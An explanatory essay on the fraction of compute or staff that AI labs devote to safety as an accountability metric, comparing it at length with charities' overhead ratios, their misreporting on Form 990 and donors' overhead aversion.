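# The share of compute or staff devoted to safety as an accountability metric for AI labs

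## What the safety share is and why people ask for it

The safety share of an AI company is the fraction of its computing power, staff or budget that goes to making its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Outsiders often ask for this number when they want to know whether a company takes safety seriously. Since 2023, researchers and forum writers have proposed that companies keep it above a fixed minimum. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate for one week in July. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

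Compute here means the computing work that AI chips do. Analysts usually count it in chip-hours, with one chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. Because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, they convert the total into hours on a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100. The relevant figure is the compute a company uses, which can differ a good deal from what it owns. Some developers mostly rent chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, while Google DeepMind and other developers inside larger firms get an allocation from the parent company.

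In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) sorts a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users. Capability research develops more powerful models and includes experiments with new ways to train them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. The two kinds of research together make up research compute. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a lab that gives more to safety has to take it from customers or capability research. The two kinds of research overlap, since much of the work is dual-use. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

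In its compute version, the safety share is then a simple fraction:

safety share = compute used for safety ÷ total compute, over the same period

Anyone who computes the safety share has to choose what counts as safety, which total to divide by, and which period to cover, and these choices can change the result considerably. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of the report a lab might publish. Capability research takes 64% of all compute, and serving customers takes 19%, plus another 2% whose output feeds back into training. Classifiers that watch for misuse take 4%, research with minimal effect on capability takes 4%, and 7% sits idle. If all of the research with minimal effect on capability is safety research, the lab could honestly report any of four safety shares from these same records. The share of total compute is 4%, or 8% if the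 misuse classifiers count as safety. The share of research compute alone is just under 6% without the classifiers, and 11% if they are added to both the numerator and the denominator.

A safety share also depends on the period it covers. Anthropic's figure covers about a week, Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had then secured covered four years. A short period can miss a large training run or be almost entirely taken up by one. A share also doesn't show growth in total compute. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps its safety share at 5% uses twice as many chip-hours for safety six months later. If the share fell to 4% in that time, the lab would still use 60% more chip-hours for safety than before.

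### What an accountability metric has to do

To hold a company to account, a number has to accurately reflect something outsiders care about and mean the same thing at every company. It also has to be hard for a company to manipulate to make itself look better. And it has to have consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract, a resignation, or at least an awkward question.

These demands conflict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition of capability work that a regulator could use to limit it. The definition should hold up even when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield observe that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet every criterion, but they reject this definition because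 it would leave companies no room to spend compute on safety. It is the easiest definition to defend against manipulation, but it would give every company a safety share of zero.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies report their compute through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

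The safety share is an input indicator, meaning that it measures what an organisation spends. Process indicators measure what the organisation does, and outcome indicators measure what results. The share shows what fraction of a lab's compute or staff went to safety work, but not whether the work was good or whether anyone acted on the findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes both the split of compute and a measure of how well the company oversees its AI agents, which is a process indicator. An outcome indicator would be the number of serious incidents or, if anyone could estimate it credibly, the chance of a catastrophe.

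An input can stand in for an outcome only as long as the two move together, and a well-known observation from monetary economics gives reason to doubt that they will. Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, made it in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. His paper, titled "Problems of Monetary Management" according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, was about steering an economy by setting targets for the money supply. He suggested that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line. In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he explains that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed many economic relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central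 banks had picked as targets.

People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general case as optimizing a useful metric so hard that further optimization does nothing or does harm. This could happen to the safety share. Suppose the labs most worried about safety currently give it the most compute, so the share indicates how worried a lab is. If a regulator then required 25% and every lab reported 25%, the share would no longer distinguish the worried labs from the others. The requirement could still be worth having if the extra compute did useful work, but outsiders would need another way to tell the labs apart.

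### Who has asked for a minimum share

The best-known demand is that major technology companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. The paper's 25 authors include some of the most cited researchers in the field.

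They argue mainly that safety research is neglected. By the estimates they cite, only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, while investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. They also argue that a company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but that this will not solve the open safety problems. Those problems need people to work on them directly, and many had attracted few people.

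This is a good argument for spending more, but a much weaker one for spending a third. The paper describes a third as comparable to what the same funders spend on capabilities and offers no further calculation. A count of publications can show that a field is small, but not how large it should be. The demand also covers research as varied as understanding the inner workings of models, reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so two companies could each reach a third with almost no work in common. It concerns money, including salaries, whereas later proposals concern compute. Bengio and colleagues also wanted outside auditors with deep access to models, and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, but they tied the one-third figure to neither. The figure reads as a plea for resources, and the idea of using such a figure to hold companies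 to account comes more from later writers.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, comes closer to a rule. The group, which forecasts AI development, wants governments to pace it by deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability. Under one option, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it for capability research instead.

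ptd (2026) made a third proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Companies would commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which scores models' capabilities on a single scale, and the share would rise after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd cites a forecast that AI able to beat top human experts at nearly everything would score about 210. Companies would therefore not have to reach the 25% share until shortly before AI reached that level.

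Unlike the one-third demand, this one comes with a derivation, so it is easier to criticise. The 25% is the midpoint of a lower-bound estimate that safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI-enabled attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. Chernobyl was about 120 to 230 times as costly, which is roughly seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles with every five ECI points, an AI disaster on that scale becomes possible at an ECI between 203 and 208.

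Most of this argument is weak. The five-point rule comes from an older relationship between the index and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and there is no basis for assuming that a model that can do tasks twice as long can do twice the damage. ptd concedes that this step is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem. A plant's safety budget buys containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build, whereas AI safety money would go to research that may or may not find a solution. The size of the plant's budget also follows from what regulators require the plant to withstand, not from a percentage fixed in advance.

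ptd's better argument is political. The post says outright that 25% is not enough, and calls it "a bad joke" beside plans that would hold research compute below 20% of the total. Its case is that companies might actually agree to 25%, and that a modest commitment with a number and a trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones.

### The case for counting inputs

The particular percentages proposed are weak, but the case for the metric itself is stronger than the proposals suggest. It begins with timing, because safety spending is visible while there is still time to object to it, whereas outcome indicators are available only after the outcome. A lab with no serious incidents may be careful or lucky, and, as the AI Futures Project points out about assessing catastrophic risk, a record of past incidents is little use against a failure that nobody can undo.

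Compute is also easier to check than most of what happens inside a company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can already estimate some totals, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does for five leading developers.

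These points make a stronger case that outsiders can check a lab's total compute than that they can check how much of it goes to safety. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, Gan notes, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Still, outsiders can check the safety share at least partly, whereas they can hardly check a company's description of its own culture.

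A large safety share is also evidence of a lab's priorities, because the lab has to give up something valuable to deliver it. A safety policy takes a few weeks to draft, but a lab that devotes a quarter of its compute to safety can't sell that compute to customers or use it to catch a rival. The compute may also matter directly, because some safety research needs a lot of it, and so does monitoring AI systems while they run.

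The AI Futures Project also argues that a minimum share of compute for safety would bind every company equally. Ideally, the project would have independent assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, because compute shares are an imperfect proxy for risk. But those estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

For now, only the companies can supply the number. The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate it from the labs' publications, but a commenter objected that the labs publish little of their work on frontier language models, which is the work that matters most. Audited reports of how companies use their compute may change that, though the case for them has nothing to do with the safety share. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly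 every plan for pacing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such reports. If they come into being, they will contain a safety share, and people will use it to rank companies whether or not anyone designed it for that.

Donors have long judged charities by a similar measure, the overhead ratio, which is the share of a charity's costs that goes to administration and fundraising. Evidence from charities suggests three ways such a measure can fail. One is gaming, in which an organisation changes what it does to improve the figure, as a lab might by running large safety experiments of little value before a reporting date. Another is reclassification, in which an organisation relabels the same work, such as by calling last year's reliability engineering safety research this year. The most lasting harm may come from underinvestment, in which an organisation spends too little on whatever the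 ratio counts against it, including things its mission depends on.

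## How charities reported lower overhead than they had

Larger US charities file a return called Form 990 each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Charities generally pay no income tax on donations, so the return mainly informs the IRS and the public. Donors and charity-rating groups use it to calculate the program ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to its mission. The overhead ratio is the remaining share.

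Both ratios come from a one-page grid. Each row is a type of cost, such as salaries or travel, which the charity divides among columns for programs, management and fundraising. Friends of Corte Madera Creek, a small charity, divided one cost of $10,611 into $7,406 for programs, $774 for management and $2,431 for fundraising in its *2025 Tax Return* (2026). It put $96,253 of the year's $101,302 in costs under programs, which gives a program ratio of 95%.

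Some costs, such as money given to a family in need, can only count as program spending. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, calculated in *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2002) that grants and direct aid made up less than 10% of the program spending that charities reported for 1994–98. The rest was salaries, supplies and other costs that can fall under any of the three headings.

A director's salary is the usual example of a cost that charities must divide between categories. She may run a food bank, keep its books and telephone its donors, and the charity has to decide how much of her pay to report as programme, administrative and fundraising expense. Few charities have good records for this. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (Wing, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) reports findings from the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study that drew on more than 250,000 Forms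 990, 1,500 survey responses and nine case studies. Barely a third of the nonprofits surveyed tracked staff time by category in every pay period. At eight of the nine case-study organisations, most employees counted wholly towards one category, and the rest estimated at the end of the year how they had spent their time. A lab whose researchers work on both safety and capability would also have to decide how much of their time to count as safety.

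### One mailing, three ratios

Joint costs, which cover both fundraising and another activity, leave even more room for judgement. GAO gives the example of a charity that pays an outside firm $1 million to send a 100-line letter, in which 90 lines educate the reader about the cause and 10 ask for money. If the charity divides the cost by counting lines, it reports $900,000 as program spending and $100,000 as fundraising. But suppose $750,000 of the fee paid for the firm's list of likely donors. Because the list is used to raise money, dividing the cost by what the fee bought would put at least $750,000 under fundraising.

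To see the effect on the ratios, suppose the charity also spends $3 million on programs, $500,000 on management and $500,000 on other fundraising, bringing its total costs to $5 million.

| Treatment of the $1 million mailing | Counted as program | Counted as fundraising | Program ratio | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by lines of text | $900,000 | $100,000 | 78% | 22% |
| Divided by what the fee bought | $250,000 | $750,000 | 65% | 35% |
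| All counted as fundraising | $0 | $1,000,000 | 60% | 40% |

The last row follows from guidance that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 1998, known as SOP 98-2. A charity may count part of a joint cost as program spending only if the activity passes three tests. Its purpose has to include the charity's mission, its audience can't consist of people chosen only because they might give, and its content has to support the mission and call on readers to do something besides donate. If the activity fails any test, the whole cost counts as fundraising. If it passes, the charity can choose how to divide the cost. GAO found that neither the IRS nor the accounting bodies required or prohibited any particular method, as long as it was reasonable and the charity applied it consistently. The form doesn't show which method the charity used.

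A charity could therefore report 78% for different reasons. Its accountant might believe that lines of text are the fairest measure. Its director might have tried several lawful methods and kept the most flattering. Or the letter might be an appeal for money padded with facts about the cause, in which case the return is false. A donor who sees only the ratio can't tell which of these happened, and researchers with access to the full return often can't either.

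### Charities that raised money at no reported cost

Researchers have had more success detecting costs that are missing altogether. In the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs. Larger nonprofits did this less often, but a quarter of those reporting $1 million to $5 million in contributions still reported zero, as did nearly a fifth of those above $5 million.

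Other counts gave similar results. GAO found that 64% of charities receiving public contributions in 1994–98 reported no fundraising expenses, but the share fell to 35% once GAO accounted for charities that had reported special-event costs. A later count by the news organisation Scripps Howard, covered by Nonprofit Quarterly, found that 41% of nonprofits with budgets above $1 million reported no fundraising expenses.

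It is unlikely that so many charities raise money at no cost, but some zeros have innocent explanations. A small charity may rely on volunteers, and a large one may consist of several legal entities that each file a return. In three of the five largest case studies, Wing and colleagues found almost all the management and fundraising costs on one entity's return, which left the others with little or no overhead. In *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024) examine how far support from related organisations accounts for the zeros, and caution researchers against treating a zero as a sign of poor reporting.

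Other zeros were mistakes. At one case-study organisation, the accounts behind the audit showed more than $500,000 in fundraising costs, but a tax professional at the firm that did the audit prepared a Form 990 that reported none. Nobody at the organisation had noticed the error when the researchers asked about it almost a year later.

Errors and differences in accounting could also make a charity look worse. One organisation lost a grant because its Form 990 showed overhead above 30% of costs, although the figure was 12% under ordinary accounting rules. Neither figure was false. The ordinary rules count donated office space and professional services as costs and the tax form leaves them out, so the two percentages had different denominators.

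A charity can also hide fundraising costs by "netting" them. Suppose a telemarketing firm raises $250,000 and keeps $150,000 as its fee. IRS instructions require the charity to report $250,000 in contributions and $150,000 in fundraising costs. A charity that nets the fee, whether deliberately or by mistake, breaks this rule by reporting only the $100,000 it received and leaving out the cost. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) gives an example in which netting raises a small charity's program ratio from 58% to 69%.

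### How much of it was deliberate

*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) used two other sources to check whether charities that reported zero fundraising costs really had none. Michelle Yetman explained the method in an interview for *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management* (Byrne, 2024). She and her co-authors searched charities' websites for signs of fundraising, and for a sample of charities they compared the Form 990, the public tax form, with the audited accounts. The audited accounts often showed fundraising costs where the Form 990 showed none, which is strong evidence of a missing cost, whereas a website that asks for donations is only weak evidence.

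A conflict between two documents shows that a return is wrong, but not that the error was deliberate. To look for evidence of intent, Krishnan and colleagues measured how much a charity or its managers stood to gain from a better ratio, since earlier research had linked both donations and managers' pay to the expenses that charities reported. Misreporting was more common where the potential gain was larger. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if all the errors were innocent, but a correlation across many charities doesn't prove that any particular one misreported deliberately.

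Keating and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using what may be the better test of accuracy. Several states require telemarketing firms to report how much they raise for each nonprofit and how much they keep. The researchers matched these reports from eight states with 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits, all of which had paid for fundraising. In 27% of the returns, the nonprofit either reported fewer contributions than its telemarketers had collected or reported no fundraising costs. In another 9%, it reported fundraising costs lower than the telemarketers' fees alone, so it must have put some of the fees in another category.

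The rates depend on which years the researchers compared, because a campaign can run across two financial years. Comparing one year of telemarketing with three years of returns is a very lenient test, and it still gave rates of 14% and 4%. Not all of the smaller group broke the rules, though, because the guidance on joint costs allows some fees to count as program spending.

Keating and colleagues attribute most of the misreporting to inexperience. The organisations that netted out their telemarketers' fees had median assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for the others. In a subsample with more detail, only 52% of them used accrual accounting, compared with 92% of the others. Accrual accounting records costs when an organisation incurs them rather than when it pays them. Nonprofits whose telemarketers kept a larger cut had more reason to hide the fee, but they were no more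 likely to do so.

That last result is the most convincing evidence for inexperience. The evidence on size is more ambiguous, because a small organisation may understand the rules and know that nobody will check. The sample also included groups such as police and fire support organisations, many of which didn't have to make their returns public. Both studies can be right if many small organisations misreport out of ignorance and some larger ones, whose donors watch the ratio, do it on purpose.

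Favourable but lawful allocation is harder to detect, since every dollar appears somewhere on the return. Ling and Roberts (2024), in *Identical ratios*, looked for it in program ratios that were suspiciously stable. They examined 17,451 annual returns from relatively large nonprofits whose total spending had changed by at least 5% that year. Such a change should normally move the program ratio, because some costs are fixed and others aren't, but in 23% of cases the ratio changed by less than 0.5%. This was more common where donations or executive pay were sensitive to the ratio, and where the nonprofit had government grants.

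Ling and Roberts also looked at which costs the nonprofits had probably shifted. Those that adjusted a single row mostly used "other expenses", a catch-all that outsiders can hardly assess. Those that adjusted several mostly used rows related to salaries, office costs and travel. They were least likely to shift accounting and legal fees, most of which the form's instructions assign to management. None of this shows that any return was false, since a nonprofit that applies the same percentages every year out of habit would also report a steady ratio. But the pattern suggests that a specific rule about where a cost belongs is harder to manipulate than a general requirement to be reasonable.

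### Managers' pay and managers' motives

In an experiment, researchers know the true ratio, so they can tell when a report is false. *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits* (Chan and Zhang, 2021) used an experiment to study how managers' pay affects honesty. Texas McCombs, Chan's business school at the University of Texas, describes the set-up in *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?* People on an online labour platform chose between managing a nonprofit, which raised money for a real charity of their choice, and another job that raised nothing. The nonprofit job was randomly set to pay some people less than the alternative and others more. Each manager then privately received a program ratio, which determined how much of the donors' money would reach the charity, and could report it truthfully or inflate it. Other participants played donors, who could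 trust the reported ratios or consider audited ones instead.

Misreporting was about as common at low pay as at high pay, but for different reasons. The low-paying job attracted people who cared about the charity, and they used the income they had given up to justify inflating the ratio. Most people who took the high-paying job wanted the money. The minority in that group who cared about the mission inflated the ratio only 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the lower-paid managers. Chan calls the feeling of having made a sacrifice a "moral license" to do something unethical later.

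The participants weren't real charity managers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common misreporting is among charities. But the experiment undermines the assumption that people who believe in a cause will report on it accurately. If the result carries over, a lab whose staff sincerely care about safety could still publish an inflated safety share.

Tying pay to performance can reduce misreporting, although the findings of Krishnan and colleagues might suggest that it always makes things worse. *Cheating for the Cause* (Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang, 2020) reports three experiments in which performance-based pay made people less likely to misreport for the benefit of a social mission. One of the experiments took place among people attending a charity's conference. People may find it harder to see a lie as selfless when it also raises their own pay.

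Managers have good reason not to answer a direct question about whether they understate their overhead. Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa, in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2024), got around this with a list experiment, in which managers report only the sum of their answers to several questions, so nobody, including the researchers, can work out what any one manager answered. In an invented example, one group of managers answers two harmless questions, such as how many board meetings they held last year and how many people they hired, and reports only the sum. A second group, chosen at random, is also asked by how many percentage points they lowered their reported overhead ratio, and reports only the sum of all three answers. If the first group averages 14 and the second averages 24, the average answer to the sensitive question is 10.

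Kim and colleagues used a version with two lists. Each group gets the sensitive question on one list and serves as the comparison group for the other, so every manager contributes to the estimate. They found that managers may lower their reported overhead ratios by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 16. At 10 points, a charity with true overhead of 30% would report 20%.

This figure is an average, so it doesn't show how many managers underreport. Every manager might take off 10 points, or half might take off 20 and the rest nothing. The method is better at detecting intent than any comparison of documents, because it relies on what managers admit. It is worse at separating lawful from false reporting, because a manager who chose a flattering accounting method and one who made up the figures could both truthfully answer "10".

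Kim and colleagues also gave nonprofit leaders short descriptions of charities and found considerable distrust of low reported overhead. The managers said they adjusted the ratio because they were competing for funding. According to Bridgespan (2009), a consultancy that advises nonprofits, many funders also know that the reported figures are artificially low, but a charity could lose major funding if it were the only one to report its true overhead. This pressure is part of the "nonprofit starvation cycle". Because of it, a ratio can keep influencing where money goes after the people who produce it, and many who use it, have stopped believing it.

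### What limited the misreporting

Audits helped most in preventing charities from leaving out costs. In the telemarketing study, an audited organisation was 34 percentage points more likely to report its contributions and fees properly than a similar one without an audit. Krishnan and colleagues likewise found less misreporting among nonprofits that used an outside accountant. Audits seem to have had less effect on how charities divided the costs they did report. Keating and colleagues found no such effect, but nearly all the organisations in that test were audited, so there were few unaudited ones for comparison.

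According to Wing and colleagues, auditors didn't consider the split between programs, management and fundraising an important part of the audit, and they didn't hold Form 990 to the standards they applied to the accounts. Such widespread underreporting, they write, "could not exist without the tolerance of the auditors". Since fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2017, US accounting standards have required all nonprofits to include a grid like the one in Form 990 in their financial statements, so auditors now have to vouch for the split. Ling and Roberts warn that making the split more prominent may also give nonprofits more reason to manage the ratio.

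The evidence on SOP 98-2, the guidance on joint costs, is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues found that it made nonprofits less likely to misreport fundraising expenses. Keating and colleagues found no change in how often nonprofits moved telemarketing fees out of the fundraising column. Only 23% of the nonprofits in their sample said they used the joint-cost standards, so the guidance may have been sound but few nonprofits used it. The IRS added a box to the 2001 form for charities to tick if they followed SOP 98-2, and the box is still on the 2025 form.

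The IRS rarely checked. According to GAO, it examined 0.73% of charities' returns in 1999 and 0.43% in 2001. Its staff for overseeing tax-exempt organisations had shrunk by about 15% since 1996, while the number of returns from charities had grown by 25%. Yetman told Byrne that the agency has little incentive to audit a form on which no tax is due.

One organisation lost its tax exemption after reporting donated goods at values it hadn't verified, which inflated its program spending and made its overhead look smaller, according to a summary of the IRS's *Determination Letter 201911006* (2019). But the IRS had also concluded that the organisation existed mainly to provide jobs and benefits to its founder and his family, so the case is poor evidence that a misleading overhead ratio alone would cost a charity its exemption.

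Who should bear the penalty may depend on why people misreport. In Chan and Zhang's experiment, penalising the nonprofit worked better when pay was low and managers cared about the mission, while penalising the manager worked better when pay was high.

State regulators had some success in reducing misreporting, but another kind may have replaced part of it. Ling and Roberts cite earlier research showing that nonprofits in states with stronger regulation were less likely to report zero or understated fundraising costs. In their own data, nonprofits in such states were more likely to report the same program ratio even as their spending changed. Their explanation is that regulators know to question a zero but may not yet know to question a ratio that never changes.

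## What the overhead ratio did to donors' choices and charities' capacity

Managers who understate their charity's overhead expect a high figure to deter donors, and the evidence suggests they are right. The best-known test is a field experiment that Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy published in *Science* in 2014. They worked with an education foundation that was launching a $20,000 program. According to Uri Gneezy's article *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion* in Behavioral Scientist, the foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years. It divided them at random into four equal groups.

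The control group received an ordinary appeal. The other three groups also learned that a private donor had given the foundation $10,000, but each group read about a different use for it. In the seed group, the money went towards the program. In the match group, it would match new donations dollar for dollar until it ran out. In the overhead-free group, it would cover all the overhead, so that every new dollar went to the program itself. Psychology Today reports the response rates and totals, from which the average gift can be calculated.

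| Group | Share who gave | Total given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.36% | $8,040 | $24 |
| Seed | 4.75% | $13,220 | $28 |
| Match | 4.41% | $12,210 | $28 |
| Overhead-free | 8.55% | $23,120 | $27 |

The overhead-free appeal raised 89% more than the match and nearly three times as much as the ordinary appeal. The average gift was about the same in all three groups with an incentive, so the extra money came from more people giving. Yet the foundation received the same $10,000 from the private donor in each of those groups, since the match group gave enough to use up the whole match. Meer (2017), in *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, points out that assigning one donor's money to overhead and another's to the program is merely an accounting exercise.

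Gneezy considers whether donors dislike overhead because they see it as a sign of bad management or corruption, or because they want to feel that their own money reached the people they meant to help. He favours the last explanation, because the foundation was no better managed or more honest when somebody else paid for its overhead. A laboratory experiment in the same paper supports him. Donations fell as overhead rose, but only when donors paid for the overhead themselves (*Researchers find a way of avoiding overhead aversion in charity donations*, 2014).

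Charles, Sloan and Schubert, in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, ran a similar experiment online with people who weren't students and got less consistent results. Donors again gave less as overhead rose if they had to pay for it. If someone else had paid, they still gave less to a charity with 33% overhead, but not to one with 67%. There is no obvious reason why the higher ratio should bother them less, so the evidence that donors dislike overhead looks stronger than the evidence for Gneezy's explanation of why they do.

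The field experiment didn't vary the size of the overhead, so it can't show how donors respond to a published ratio. Meer reviews studies that give more direct evidence. In workplace giving campaigns, when a charity's overhead ratio rose, people were less likely to give to it and gave less. On a website where teachers request money for classroom projects, donors avoided projects with relatively high administrative costs, even though the website set those costs and they were unrelated to project quality.

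Donors don't seem to have a settled idea of how much overhead is too much. In a 2001 survey cited by Bridgespan's Gregory and Howard (2009), more than half of American adults thought overhead should be 20% or less. *How High Is Too High?*, a survey experiment with ratios of 5%, 20%, 35% and 50%, found that giving to human-service charities dropped substantially at 35%. But in an experiment described in Philanthropy Daily, the share of people who chose one of two similar charities fell from 66% to under 30% when they heard that some of the money would cover overhead, whether it was 20% or 50%.

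Donors still prefer charities with low overhead. In the UK Charity Commission's 2025 research on public trust, 53% of respondents named the proportion of donations that reaches the cause as their top concern, according to Neill-Eagle in *The overhead ratio myth*. In *The charity capacity curse*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat overhead aversion as established and ask whether signs of a charity's effectiveness increase donations when nothing else changes.

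### Why donors rely on the ratio

Donors may rely on the overhead ratio because it is easy to judge, even if they care more about something else. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) defines this bias as weighting an attribute in proportion to how easy it is to evaluate. In the paper's first study, 94 Americans said how much they would give to hypothetical charities. For every $1,000 donated, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while Charity B spent $50 and saved two.

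People who saw only one charity offered an average of $254 to Charity B or $156 to Charity A. People who saw both offered more to A, $310 compared with $102 for B. Someone who sees only A can't tell whether saving five lives for $1,000 is a lot, but spending 60% on administration looks bad even without a comparison. Seeing B too makes the number of lives easy to judge.

Another of the four studies varied overhead and effectiveness separately. People who saw a single charity with 5% overhead gave amounts that did not differ significantly whether it saved five lives or two. People who saw two charities gave more on average to the one that saved five lives, even when it had 90% overhead, although in that case the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But they gave that charity only $241, compared with $358 for an equally effective charity with 5% overhead. So donors also seem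 to dislike overhead itself, or to suspect that it is a sign of something worse.

Donors also respond to how a number is presented. When Caviola and colleagues described a charity as saving "2 lives out of every 10 who are at risk" instead of 2 lives, the average donation fell from $287 to $224. A ratio has a built-in scale from 0 to 100%, so people feel able to judge it without knowing anything else. They feel equally able to judge a lab's safety share, because 6% sounds low even to someone who doesn't know what the work achieved.

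The donations in these studies were hypothetical and the online samples were small, but *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) replicated the first study and extended it to animal charities. Applying the remedy is a harder problem, because side-by-side comparison depended on a reliable count of lives saved, which the researchers supplied but real donors almost never have.

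### What the next dollar does

The overhead ratio can mislead even a donor who understands how charities calculate it. It describes the average dollar a charity spent last year, but a donor deciding whether to give needs to know what one more dollar will do. Suppose two charities, Northside and Southside, each spend $1 million a year on meals. Northside's finance office and general manager cost the same however many meals it serves, and their work on contracts keeps the price of a meal down to $2. Southside has little management and pays $4 a meal. Most of its overhead is card fees and fundraisers' commissions, which grow in line with donations.

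| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead ratio | 30% | 10% |
| Spending on meals | $700,000 | $900,000 |
| Cost of one meal | $2 | $4 |
| Meals per year | 350,000 | 225,000 |
| Meals from the next $1,000 | 500 | 225 |

All of the next $1,000 given to Northside would buy food, because its other income already pays for the finance office and the manager. A donor who goes by the overhead ratio would expect only $700 of it to buy food, compared with $900 at Southside, and would choose Southside. Northside also gets twice as many meals for each dollar it spends on food, which no overhead ratio measures.

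The economist Richard Steinberg made the argument about averages in 1986, in *Should donors care about fundraising?* As Meer explains it, a charity that wants to maximise the money left for its programs should keep spending on fundraising until the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar. A small gift doesn't change that point, so the charity has no reason to spend any of the gift on more fundraising, however high its average ratio is.

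This argument assumes that the charity already spends the right amount. A charity that exists mainly to enrich its fundraisers may waste the next dollar as it wasted the last. A large grant may also require new administrators, and a small donor can rely on the argument only because other donors have already paid the fixed costs. Still, the argument has some empirical support. Tinkelman (2006), in *The Decision-Usefulness of Nonprofit Fundraising Ratios*, examined three large data sets and found results consistent with the theory that past average ratios generally differ from future marginal ones. Meer adds that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which studies charities' impact in depth, had somewhat higher overhead than those it reviewed and didn't recommend.

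The same distinction applies to a lab's compute. A safety share of 6% is an average over all the compute the lab used in some period, but someone who wants to know what the lab will do with a new data centre needs to know how it will divide the additional compute.

### The starvation cycle

Donors' dislike of overhead can change what charities spend as well as what they report. In Gregory and Howard's account of the nonprofit starvation cycle, funders start with unrealistic expectations of what it costs to run a charity. Charities feel pressure to meet those expectations, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. Funders see the low figures, conclude that charities can manage on so little, and over time expect them to do more with less.

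Gregory and Howard studied four youth charities, all with government contracts that allowed at most 15% for indirect costs such as finance and human resources. The charities reported overhead of 13–22%, but their actual overhead was 17–35%. Another of Bridgespan's clients found that administering one government grant took about 31% of its value, although the funder had specified 13%.

*Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) compares the process to a price war, because each charity that reports a low ratio makes the others look expensive. The overhead-free offer that worked well for Gneezy's foundation can add to the pressure. Some charities, such as charity: water, promise that all public donations go to programs because a separate group of donors pays the overhead. Lecy and Searing call this misleading, since these charities spend about as much on overhead as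 others do. Donors who hear one charity promise 0% may question why another needs 20%.

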